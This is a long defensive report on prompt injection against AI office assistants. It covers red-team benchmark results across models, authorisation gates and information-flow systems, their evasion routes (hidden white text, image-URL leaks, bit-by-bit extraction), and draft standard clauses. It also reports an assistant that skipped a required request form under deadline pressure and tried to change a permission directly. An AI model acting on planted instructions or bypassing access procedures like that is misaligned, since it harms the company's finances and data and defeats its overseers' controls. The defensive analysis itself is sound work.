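Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, and its competitors' models through their public interfaces, which may include some. Any resulting bias should have favoured the competitors. A bigger concern is that the 1,130 attacks are a fixed set that nobody wrote to beat Opus 5. Anthropic warns in the same chapter that fixed sets can give false confidence. When it published the card, it was still setting up a bug bounty in which outsiders would attack Opus 5 directly.

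The reports on newer models are harder to compare. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, claims results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test it reports, but also says that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in at least some circumstances. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra "significantly more robust" to injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is encouraging but too vague to use as a limit in a standard.

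*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for the model: 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. If those are shares of test cases, GPT-6 Sol failed about one in 35 indirect cases and one in 10,000 direct cases. These aren't Gray Swan results, so they don't show whether GPT-6 Sol would beat its predecessor's 3.1% on a single attempt.

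The security vendor PromptArmor claims that the attacks in *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, succeed against leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Like Gray Swan, PromptArmor has an interest in finding such weaknesses. Still, the claim is a reminder that a model's score reflects only the attacks it was tested against.

Outside testing before release is becoming more common. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists Gray Swan's injection arena and a public bug bounty among the third-party tests of an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download.

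### Browsers, code and screens

Anthropic also tested its models separately for different kinds of work, against attackers that refine their attacks as they go. For coding and computer use, it used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attack tool, with 200 attempts per scenario. For browsing, it ran its own test using attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against models with thinking switched on, first without safeguards and then with them. The safeguards were probes for coding and computer use, and auto mode for browsing.

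| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |

No model is the most robust at every kind of work. Mythos 5 came close to the best on the Gray Swan benchmark and in coding, but without safeguards it failed in nearly a third of the browser attempts. Sonnet 5 was the best of the four at browsing and the third best at computer use. Dziemian and colleagues also found only a weak, statistically insignificant link between a model's general ability and its resistance to manipulation. So a requirement to use a robust model would be a poor one unless it named the kind of work.

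Safeguards helped most in the browser, where auto mode stopped every attack on Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. They helped much less with computer use, where Opus 4.8 still failed in about 5% of attempts. Safeguards can also improve quickly. On an earlier browser test, with 100 attempts per scenario, Anthropic measured attack success rates of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with its older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones.

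The test conditions differ somewhat from those in a company. For coding, Shade had been tuned against earlier models on the same scenarios, and Anthropic reused it on the new models without tuning it to their weaknesses. Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs with probes, but Anthropic tested it only with no safeguards or with full auto mode, so the table has no figure for a Cowork user with auto mode off. The tables also omit how often auto mode blocks legitimate work, which could determine whether anyone in an accounts office keeps it on.

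### What fifteen attempts do to a small number

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For GPT-5.6 Sol that gives 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38%, but the measured figure was 20.0%. Other results show a similar gap, including those for Claude Opus 4.5 on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

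| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, 2026 benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
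| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 13 of 40 scenarios (33%) |
| Claude Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 1 of 14 scenarios (7%) |

Scenarios differ in difficulty, as the computer-use test shows. Its 0.54% success rate over 2,800 attempts amounts to about 15 successes, all in one scenario. Attacks in that scenario succeeded about once in every 13 attempts, while all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 scenarios failed. An attacker who fails five times is probably facing one of the hard scenarios, so the next attempt is less likely to succeed than the average rate would imply.

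Something similar probably explains the figures for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts succeeded 14% of the time in 22 of every 100 scenarios and never in the other 78, the average success rate would be 3.1% per attempt. At least one of 15 attempts would succeed in just under 20% of scenarios, which is almost exactly what Anthropic measured. Even after a thousand attempts, the figure would only reach 22%. Other mixtures would also fit the two numbers, so this is only an illustration.

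A company whose work resembles the scenarios that were hard to attack can expect a lower attack success rate than the published average, but for one whose work resembles the easy scenarios, the relevant rate is 14% per attempt, more than four times that average. A company can't tell from the average which group it is in, so it would have to test its own assistant on its own tasks.

Whether attempts are independent also stops mattering when the attacker has many targets. If he sends one email to each of 1,000 companies, the expected number of successes is 1,000 times the average success rate, however much the difficulty varies between companies. At the benchmark's single-attempt rates, that is about 31 successes if all the companies use GPT-5.6 Sol, or two if they all use Claude Opus 5. The true numbers should be lower, because real attackers know less about their targets and most will write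 worse attacks than the ones Gray Swan selected. But emails cost almost nothing, and one redirected payment could pay for a very large number of them.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

There is more reason to be optimistic about models resisting manipulation than there was a year ago. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the success rate of injection attacks without any safeguards fell to less than a tenth of its earlier level in coding and about an eighth in the browser. The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved injection for browser agents. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, as quoted in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*, puts the success rate at "~0" when trained resistance, probes and auto mode work together. Companies let people make payments even though people fall for fraudulent emails, so an assistant that falls for fewer of them might be an improvement.

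The Decoder notes that the zero in its headline depends on auto mode in products such as Claude Cowork. For a company that connects the bare model to its own browser tools, the relevant figure is 3.70%. Anthropic argues that auto mode helps because an attack has to defeat two layers separately, one that inspects incoming data and one that inspects outgoing actions. This argument is sound when the layers fail on different attacks, but weaker for a message that looks like ordinary business both coming in and going out, such as the black-type notice of a new bank account. Researchers got data out of Microsoft's Copilot even though customers had a filter for injections.

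The comparison with people is also limited because every customer of a model runs the same weights. A fraud that fools one clerk may not fool the next, but an attack on a model keeps working until the developer changes the weights or a filter catches it. Dziemian and colleagues found that, for the more robust models, at least half of the successful attacks worked again when rerun.

Others, like David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubt that prompt injection will ever have a complete fix. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. The security writer Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that prevention is known to be impossible in the general case, but adds that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases."

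A commenter on Schneier's post replied that the paper behind the claim concerns jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, and doesn't prove anything about injection. The commenter found it plausible that models reading a single stream of input can always be confused, but thought other architectures might not have this problem. Another reader answered that two parties who share a secret can always hide a message from an observer, so no filter can catch everything. That seems right about filters, but it doesn't show that a model must obey a message the filter missed. Calling a defense impossible is probably too strong, at least for models that nobody has built yet.

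For a standard, though, the proof matters less than the dispute suggests, because no developer quoted here guarantees that its current model will ignore every planted instruction. They report only how often attacks succeed in tests with certain tasks and certain attackers. PYMNTS describes even a 1% success rate on an earlier Anthropic browser test as a meaningful risk.

A low measured rate of successful manipulation may be good enough for an assistant that sorts newsletters, where a mistake wastes a few minutes, but not as the only protection for a supplier's bank details, because the bank may not be able to recover the money and the attacker can choose when and how often to try. Requiring vendors to test their models and publish the results would still be worthwhile, since a company choosing between the models in the first table could cut its exposure tenfold. But protecting the payment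 takes a requirement that holds even when the model is fooled, such as Willison and Bista's rule of dropping a model's privileges while it reads outside text.

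## Can permissions enforced outside the model contain a manipulated assistant?

A language model can only propose a change to a bank record. It writes out an action, such as a call to the accounts system with a supplier's name and a new account number, and ordinary software carries it out. Between these steps, a developer can add an authorisation gate, software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action under rules the model can't edit. Even if the white text in the cleaning firm's email fooled the model completely, the gate could still block the change to the supplier register.

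Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* says designers should assume that an attacker can use an injection to make an assistant do anything its user could ask of it. A permission gate outside the model limits what the assistant can do. In *Authority Is Not a String*, Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026) planted instructions in small software projects and asked a coding assistant to fix a bug in each. With their gate in place, the model proposed the attacker's action in 34 of 75 runs, but the action took effect in only 3.

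### What a gate can check

A gate helps only if every action goes through it. One flaw in Microsoft's Copilot let data out through image web addresses, and a gate on tool calls alone would probably have missed it, because displaying an image in a reply isn't normally a tool call. Bouras and colleagues describe a similar problem with commands. An assistant that may run a project's tests also runs whatever code those tests load, so the company has to isolate that process as well.

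The simplest rule is a list of tools the assistant may use. A stricter gate grants permission for one action at a time. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a gate of this kind that sits between the assistant and its tools and issues capability tokens. These resemble the credentials Hardy preferred, and each permits one kind of action on one resource. When the model proposes a call, the gate checks it against a written policy and, if the call passes, signs a token that works only for that agent in that session. In the paper's sample banking policy, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. To get one, the agent must already hold a token for checking the balance and must declare a purpose from a short list, such as paying a bill. By contrast, the clerk's OAuth approval in the accounts office might keep working for months.

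These limits protect well against stolen tokens and repeated misuse, but less well against a single forged payment, which takes one call and a few seconds. The declared purpose also adds little protection, because the model supplies it and an attacker can tell the model what to declare.

AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent. The score starts at 0.8 and drops by 30% whenever the gate refuses a call or the company's software flags one as abnormal. After three such events the score is about 0.27, and the gate cuts the agent off. This makes it harder for an attacker to keep probing, but it might also let an attacker shut down the accounts assistant by sending three injections that trigger refused or flagged calls.

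When one agent hands work to another, the gate can require the second agent's permission to be a reduced copy of the first's. Suppose a token permits action *a* on resource *r*, for at most *b* calls, until time *e*, with *d* further handovers allowed. AgentCap accepts a delegated token with values *a′*, *r′*, *b′*, *e′* and *d′* only if

*a′* = *a*, *r′* = *r*, *b′* ≤ *b*, *e′* ≤ *e* and *d′* < *d*.

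The last condition also means that every chain of delegation has to end.

The Agentic Principal Chain, the system Muruaga proposes, also passes prohibitions from one agent to the next. Each agent has a set of permitted resources *R*₁, permitted actions *A*₁ and forbidden combinations of actions *X*₁. If the next agent's role has the sets *R*₂, *A*₂ and *X*₂, that agent receives *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ and *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂, so each handoff can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but not the reverse. The gate records what the agents have done in the session. Once any agent has read a confidential document, the gate can block all of them from sending email outside the company. It can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a secret, copying it into a new file and sending that file to a colleague.

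None of these rules depends on where the new account number came from. To check that, the gate needs provenance labels, which record the origin of each piece of data. The simplest scheme marks data as trusted or untrusted, and treats anything derived from both as untrusted. The gate can then require a payment's recipient to come from a trusted source, while allowing the description to come from anywhere. Labels can also record who may read something. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of the two.

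Labels are awkward with an ordinary assistant, though, because the model reads everything as a single stream. Once it has read one outside email, anything it writes might reflect that email and has to count as untrusted. The gate would then refuse most useful actions for the rest of the session. To avoid this, a developer can keep outside email away from the model that plans the work.

### CaMeL and FIDES

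Simon Willison suggested such an arrangement in 2023, under the name "dual LLM". One model plans the work and can use tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. In 2025 Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined this with provenance labels in a system called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on it, describes how it works:

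1. The planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program, in a restricted form of Python, that sets out the steps of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model extracts it. The interpreter stores the result as a variable, tagged with its source and with the people who may read it.
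4. The interpreter checks those tags against the security policy before it passes the variable to a tool.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that text in an email can affect which of the program's existing branches runs but can't add a step. If the clerk asks only for a summary of the morning's mail, the program has no step that edits the register, and the white text can't create one. If she asks the assistant to process suppliers' notices, the program probably does have such a step. CaMeL needs the tags for cases like this, in which the attacker only has to supply the account number.

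Tags are hard to track correctly. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that secrets can escape CaMeL through steps the program skips. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and changes it to "not rich" only if a bank balance is low. Otherwise, the program skips the change and CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though it reveals that the balance isn't low. They also found that CaMeL retries a failed program in ordinary Python code that doesn't track tags, and an attacker could use the retries to extract a secret one bit at a time. Their own system, which comes with machine-checked proofs about information flow, resisted all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on a set of banking tasks.

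*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a more flexible design from Microsoft. Its planning model chooses one step at a time instead of writing the whole program first. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES replaces it with a variable name, and the planner can pass the contents along without reading them. The planner can also have the quarantined model answer a restricted question about the text, such as whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. A yes-or-no answer leaves almost no room for an injected instruction. If the planner instead opens the variable and reads everything, FIDES treats its later decisions as untrusted.

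Under FIDES's two main rules, an action with consequences, such as a bank transfer, must result from a trusted decision, and information may go only to people its label allows to read it. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for developers, in May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 legitimate tasks in a simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace, along with attacks planted in the data. Using GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an assistant without defences and none against FIDES. (The benchmark's own scoring counted three successes against FIDES, which the researchers put down to scoring errors or harmless actions.)

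Costa and colleagues write in their summary that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic assistant, but that assistant was under the same security rules. Without any rules, the basic assistant completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 50% for FIDES. The gap was widest in the banking setting, at 99% compared with 53%. Costa and colleagues found that most of FIDES's failures happened because the rules worked as intended. Many banking tasks, for example, involve reading a file and doing what it says, which the rules exist to prevent. Garby and colleagues found a similar problem with CaMeL, which completed about half as many of the banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off.

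### Three systems from 2026

The systems from 2026 mostly lose less legitimate work. The table includes FIDES for comparison.

| System and model | Test | Successful attacks, without and then with the defence | Change in legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 152, then 0 | −34 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, 949 attacked runs | 45.6%, then 5.1% | −3.1 points |
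| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | AgentDojo, 949 attacked runs | 33.2%, then 0% | −7.2 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | InjecAgent, 1,054 attacked runs | 23.2%, then 8.6% | −11.7 points |
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | InjecAgent, 1,054 attacked runs | 12.0%, then 0% | −5.9 points |
| CapScope, Qwen3.5-Flash | Five bug fixes, 75 runs with and 75 without | 47 of 75, then 3 of 75 | −5 points (72 repairs, then 68) |
| Agentic Principal Chain, Claude models | AgentDojo with forced attacks, 609 cases | Sending data or money out: 75–100%, then 0% | −8.6 points if a person approves risky actions, −13.9 if nobody does |

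The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the models, tasks and security policies all differ. The researchers behind each system also wrote its policies, or the software that generates them.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies from descriptions of the tools and legitimate tasks, and didn't change them once testing began. That was a reasonable precaution, but they ran each test only once and didn't adapt the attacks to AgentCap. The attacks that still worked on GPT-4o either aimed only to change the text of a reply, used a tool argument that the policy didn't protect, or came through an unlabelled data field. Each AgentCap check takes less than a fifth of a millisecond, which is negligible next to the time a model takes to answer.

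CapScope, the gate that Bouras and colleagues built, sets permissions before the assistant reads any file. A separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files, and predicts which files and commands the task will need. The software then makes those permissions a fixed upper limit and gives each agent some of them. The agent that edits code gets access to the relevant files, and the one that runs the tests can't make edits to code.

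Giving each agent separate permissions accounts for much of the benefit. A conventional list of forbidden actions, such as deleting everything or reading password files, hardly helped, and 46 of 75 attacks succeeded. A policy tailored to the task but shared by all the agents reduced that to 33. The shared policy had to allow code edits so that one agent could fix the bug, but this also let the agent reading the attacker's text edit code. With separate permissions, 3 attacks succeeded. The test was small, covering five short Python repairs and one model.

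CapScope also more than doubled the average time per run, from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because a manipulated model often repeats a refused call. In 27 of the 34 runs in which the model proposed the attacker's action, it did so repeatedly. AgentCap and CapScope both give the model the reason for a refusal so that it can look for a permitted alternative, but an attacker may be able to learn the rules from the same messages. Subramanian and Sengupta recommend that the module holding an agent's credentials give the same message for every refusal.

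Muruaga tested his gate on the assumption that the injection always works. He inserted the attacker's tool call after the assistant's first legitimate step, so the model's resistance made no difference. This is the most direct test of a gate in the table, and no attempt to send data or money out succeeded. The success rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for attacks that deleted things and from 90.5% to 12.1% for attacks that altered records. Muruaga also tried 23 attacks that he designed himself with full knowledge of the rules. He is the system's only author and has ties to several industry groups that work on AI security.

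### The cleaning invoice at the gate

Suppose the accounts office puts a gate like AgentCap in front of the supplier register and the payment list. The white text fools the model again, and it proposes replacing the cleaning firm's account number with the one in the email.

If the gate checks only the tool's name, it allows the change, just as the OAuth checks did, because the accounts assistant is permitted to edit suppliers.

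Suppose the policy also protects the account number, as AgentCap's sample policy protects the recipient of a payment. The gate has recorded which values each source supplied. It finds the new number only in the body of an outside email, which the policy labels untrusted, so it refuses the change and logs the reason. The assistant can still prepare the payment with the old number from the register, and the money goes to the cleaning firm.

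Other rules would stop the forgery too, but they differ in how much honest work they stop.

| Rule at the gate | Forged change | Effect on honest work |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant may use the tool that edits suppliers | Goes through | None |
| No agent may edit bank details after reading outside mail | Refused | The assistant can't enter a change later in the session, even if the clerk types it herself |
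| The agent that reads mail can't edit the register | Refused, unless another agent acts on what the mail reader reports | The office has to divide the work between agents |
| A new account number may not come from an email | Refused | A person has to confirm genuine changes that arrive by email |

The provenance rule in the last row fits this office best. It also blocks a genuine change of bank, so the clerk has to confirm the change by phone and enter it herself, which a careful office would require anyway.

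The rule depends on correct labels, though. AgentCap treats the user's request as trusted, so if the clerk copies the email into the chat window and asks the assistant to handle it, the attacker's number becomes trusted as well. An attacker could also have the assistant save the number in the register's notes field today and use it tomorrow. To catch this, the gate would have to keep a record overnight that the note came from an email, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave tracking across sessions and in an assistant's long-term memory to future work. Muruaga's gate has the same gap because it discards its record of an agent's earlier actions when a session ends.

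### Harm within the rules

In a test by Dziemian and colleagues, a planted marketing email made an assistant hide a message about a contract deadline. A gate would probably not have stopped this, because marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, no data leaves the company, and the summary goes to the person who asked for it. Costa and colleagues give a similar example in which an email tells the quarantined model to return an empty summary. FIDES stops the email from triggering new actions, but it can't ensure that the summary is correct.

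The problem extends beyond small nuisances. InjecAgent, the other benchmark in the table, includes 510 attacks that do direct harm, often through a single action the assistant is permitted to take. Muruaga's gate stopped all 544 attacks that tried to steal data, but it let through 60.4% of the direct-harm attacks. He treats those as a job for software that checks the details of each action.

Checking the details would help in many of these cases, but some details have to come from outsiders. The accounts assistant has to take the amount due from the supplier's invoice, so a rule that amounts may not come from emails would stop every payment. To catch a bill for €900 instead of €600 from the cleaning firm, or someone posing as it, the company would need to compare the invoice with a purchase order or a contract, a check accountants used long before language models.

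Companies can also make this kind of harm easier to notice and undo. Ordinary software could list every message the assistant has marked as read, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's summary. FIDES can also enforce a stricter rule that every argument of an action must come from a trusted source, but then the assistant can't send anyone a summary of outside mail. I expect most companies to reserve such rules for payments and other actions that are hard to reverse.

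### Writing the rules

Someone has to decide which tools are dangerous, which arguments need protection and which data to trust. Muruaga sorted 13 tools in AgentDojo's bank setting into six kinds of action, then listed five forbidden pairs and three longer forbidden sequences. For the office setting, which has 32 tools, he listed seven pairs and eight sequences. That is manageable, and he argues the list grows with the number of outcomes a company wants to prevent, not the number of tools.

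Small mistakes in the list can allow data theft. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair from the InjecAgent policy, the success rate of data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. Mistakes that make a policy too strict block legitimate work. AgentCap includes a program that checks a policy before use, and in a sample customer service policy it found two contradictory rules that prevented any agent from ever deleting a customer record.

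The benchmarks also make labelling look easier than it is. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. That allows a clean comparison between defences, but a company doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use.

Language models can write the rules, but those rules sometimes block legitimate work. In two of CapScope's 75 runs, the preliminary model call left out a permission that the repair needed. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also tested Progent, a similar gate whose policies a model generates for each task. Progent completed 68% of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks, compared with 78% for AgentCap, and its failures were often due to the generated policy not anticipating a legitimate value. Muruaga found his system about as useful as Progent with handwritten policies. The models and versions differed, but together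 the results suggest that careful human work on the policy still raises task completion by several percentage points.

### Lost work and tired approvers

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of the people behind FIDES, objects to the usual way of measuring lost work. Real products rarely let an unprotected assistant act freely. GitHub Copilot's chat, for example, asks the user to approve every tool call that does more than read. A fair comparison should therefore count how often each assistant has to interrupt the user.

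Prudentia's developers compared it with FIDES, the system it improves on, and an ordinary assistant on AgentDojo, using OpenAI's o3-mini model. When no one was available to approve actions, the ordinary assistant completed 24% of tasks, FIDES 50%, and Prudentia 59%. With approvals allowed, the ordinary assistant needed about 48 across all the tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 19. Prudentia's planning model is given the security rules, so it can choose steps that don't break them. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES but completed slightly fewer tasks.

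This is a good answer to the complaint that gates make assistants useless, at least for companies that would otherwise have employees approve each action. It doesn't help a company that wants the assistant to act on what it reads in emails without asking anyone. On such tasks, the assistant has to ask, refuse or take the risk.

Fewer prompts should also make people less likely to click "allow" out of habit, a problem that Kolluri and colleagues call "confirmation fatigue". Their experiments don't measure this problem because the researchers assume that a person always approves legitimate actions and always stops an attack. The protection would be weaker than their results imply if a tired person approved an attack without checking it.

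Prudentia avoids some prompts by asking the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten harmless chores, the user approves once instead of ten times. But the clerk would probably vouch for the cleaning firm's email, because she can't see the white text, and the hidden paragraph would then count as trusted for the rest of the task. When bank details are involved, it might be better to ask her to approve each action.

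The content of permission prompts probably matters at least as much as their number. In the holiday example from Subramanian and Sengupta, the agents first get permission only to hold flights and hotel rooms. The traveller then sees the whole plan, and her approval produces new tokens for the exact amounts. In the accounts office, the clerk learns nothing useful from "Allow the assistant to update a supplier?", but she might phone to check if the prompt were "Replace the cleaning firm's account number with one found only in this morning's email?" Provenance labels give a gate the information needed to generate the second prompt. Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing users where data came from, but they leave the design of such prompts to future work.

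## What would a standard for AI access control need to specify?

The gates that did well in tests followed policies their own designers had written. A standard would have to be precise enough for every other vendor to build from it, and for an assessor to check the result. In October 2026 NIST published an outline of part of such a standard.

### NIST's ten tenets

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which Booth wrote with two NIST colleagues and one from the research organisation MITRE, sets out ten principles. As Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises them, each agent should have its own identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should become involved as the stakes rise. The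 rules on what an agent may do should stay separate from the agent's own decisions about what to try. A tamper-evident log that the agent can't alter should record its actions.

NIST intends companies to combine the tenets. Stopping a confused deputy, for example, requires delegation, least privilege, separate policy and deterministic access decisions (the same inputs always produce the same decision). How a company applies the tenets should depend on the risk of the agent's transactions, its environment, and the data and tools it can use. NIST also says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", which fits the test results for trained models.

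The agency concedes that today's standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. OpenID Foundation (2026) had told NIST in March of a similar gap between the fine-grained control people expect over agents and what identity systems provide.

The ten tenets are also principles, so a company that agrees with all of them must still decide what each one requires. Biometric Update describes prompt injection, one of the threats the tenets address, as untrusted input that tricks an agent into expanding its own reach. The forged change of bank details in the accounts office did not require the assistant to expand its reach, because it already had permission to edit supplier records.

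### Least privilege on paper

A standard needs to specify more than "The operator shall apply least privilege", where the operator is the company that runs the assistant. Much official advice is about as general as that. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, summarises joint guidance from five countries as telling organisations not to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. That is sensible guidance but too vague to be a requirement.

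Before an assessor's visit, an accounts office lists everything its AI assistant can access. The office then removes its access to the payroll files and an old permission to release payments. Four permissions remain: read the accounts mailbox, read invoices, edit suppliers and prepare payments. The IT department records the duty that requires each one. "Edit suppliers" stays because the assistant keeps the supplier register up to date. The assessor compares the list with the actual settings, finds that they match, and passes the office.

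The next morning the cleaning firm's email arrives with its white text. The assistant uses its permission to edit supplier records, and the clerk releases the payment to the attacker.

The IT department worked out in good faith the least access that the assistant's whole job requires, although this invoice required only reading the register. A longer definition might not have helped. Ibrahim and Li say that an agent's authority should be explicitly delegated, limited, contextual, recursively controllable and auditable. The office could also claim to meet these requirements, since the clerk gave her consent, the role is narrow, the assistant works only in office hours, no second agent is involved and the log is complete.

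A requirement that would have caught the problem might read: "While the assistant is processing a message from outside the company, it shall have no permission to change a supplier's bank details, phone number or email address." An assessor can test this by sending such a message and then checking the register. The phone number matters because the clerk checks a change of bank by calling the number on file. If an email can change that number, the attacker can replace it with one email and request the change of bank with another a week later, and the clerk's call will reach the attacker.

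The clauses below are meant to be equally specific about the rest of the system. No standards body has adopted this wording, and the figures are only examples.

### Who is covered, and who is asking

> **Clause 1, scope and roles.** This standard applies to any product in which a language model reads material from outsiders and can change records, spend money or send data out. The vendor shall list every route by which data can leave. The vendor and the operator shall state which of them is responsible for each clause.

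According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Input on AI Agent Identity Standards*, NIST's concept paper on agent identity leaves out standalone models and retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents for a model to answer from. A standard should cover both, although leaving them out is reasonable for a laboratory project. One of the Copilot flaws let data out through the web addresses of images, and a product that only answers questions could have the same flaw. An assessor could check the vendor's list of ways data can leave the product by running it on a network that records all traffic, having it display images and produce documents, and looking for routes that the list omits.

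> **Clause 2 (identity)** Each request the assistant makes to another system shall separately identify the logged-in user, the assistant and the operator. The assistant shall not use a person's password or an account that several users share.

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* illustrates the risk of letting an assistant act through a shared administrator account. In its example, a hypothetical employee, Emily, asks an assistant for access to a dashboard, and the assistant uses the shared account because that was the quickest way to get the product working. A document with hidden instructions could then make the assistant grant access to the wrong person. The grant would look legitimate because it came from an administrator's account, and the log wouldn't show who had requested it.

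The assessor can test this clause by repeating the trick from the accounts office. She logs in as a warehouse worker, tells the assistant she is the finance director and asks it to add a new supplier. The accounts system must receive the warehouse worker's identity and refuse the request.

The clause is harder to apply to consumer products. NIST's August post says a business may be unable to tell an agent from the customer whose password it is using. FIDO, an industry group that works on login standards, is in the early stages of looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user. A first version of the standard might have to limit this clause to workplaces, where the operator controls the logins.

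> Clause 3, claims of authority. No statement in the model's input or output shall create, extend or transfer a permission.

This requirement covers someone falsely claiming to be the finance director, and also an email that says "Accounts approved this on Friday". It also applies to the model's output, because a fooled model may pass the claim on to the next program as its own conclusion. An assessor can test it by making the same request with and without the claim. The model may respond differently, but the gate has to make the same decision if the proposed action is the same.

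OpenAI similarly advises enterprises to prevent untrusted context from "independently authorizing consequential actions". A standard would have to define "independently". If the clerk asks the assistant to process the morning's mail and an email contains a new account number, a vendor could argue that the clerk authorised the change.

### Permissions and where to enforce them

> **Clause 4. Format of permissions.** Each permission shall state, in a form that software can check, the assistant, the user, the action, the exact record, any limits on amounts or other values, and the expiry time. A permission for an action that needs a person's approval shall work only once.

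In the dashboard example, Emily's confirmation creates a record of the agent, her account, the dashboard and the one permitted action, submitting a single request for viewing access. The request system checks the assistant's submission against this record and accepts a matching submission only once. If the reply is lost and the assistant tries again, the system returns the original tracking number without creating a second request. A payment system needs the same behaviour, because otherwise it could pay the cleaning firm twice if a connection drops.

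An assessor can check most of this clause with four quick tests: using a permission twice, changing the amount, trying to use the permission after it expires, and interrupting the connection halfway through a payment. Without the clause, an attacker who controls the assistant could turn one approval into many payments.

People disagree about how to encode such a permission. SpruceID, an identity vendor, has asked NIST to compare OAuth delegation with credentials that carry the capability, on scalability, security and the work of running each. Until someone publishes that comparison, a standard could fix the fields and leave the encoding open, but two conforming products might then be unable to read each other's permissions.

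> **Clause 5, enforcement.** Software outside the model shall allow or refuse each action under rules the model cannot change. Systems that hold protected data shall reject any request that bypasses this check.

AWS, which sells infrastructure of this kind, calls deterministic controls outside the agent's reasoning the most important architectural principle in agent security.

The second sentence of the clause matters as much as the first. The Biometric Update article describes a test of an assistant that was supposed to file access requests. Nobody attacked the assistant, but when a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, it skipped the request form within seconds and tried to change the permission directly.

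An assessor can test the gate without having to fool a model. She can replace the model with a short script that proposes every forbidden action, then use the assistant's credentials to contact the accounts system directly. If anything gets through, the product fails, however well the real model behaves.

### Outside text and memory

> **Clause 6. Untrusted content.** The product shall record the source of every value in a proposed action. The operator shall list protected fields and trusted sources. The gate shall refuse any value for a protected field that it cannot trace to a trusted source.

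The clause requires a trusted source, which is safer than forbidding untrusted ones. If a model copies an account number from an email and adds spaces, software that looks for the exact number in earlier emails could miss the match. A rule against email sources would then let the number through, but under this clause the gate refuses it because the number's source is unknown.

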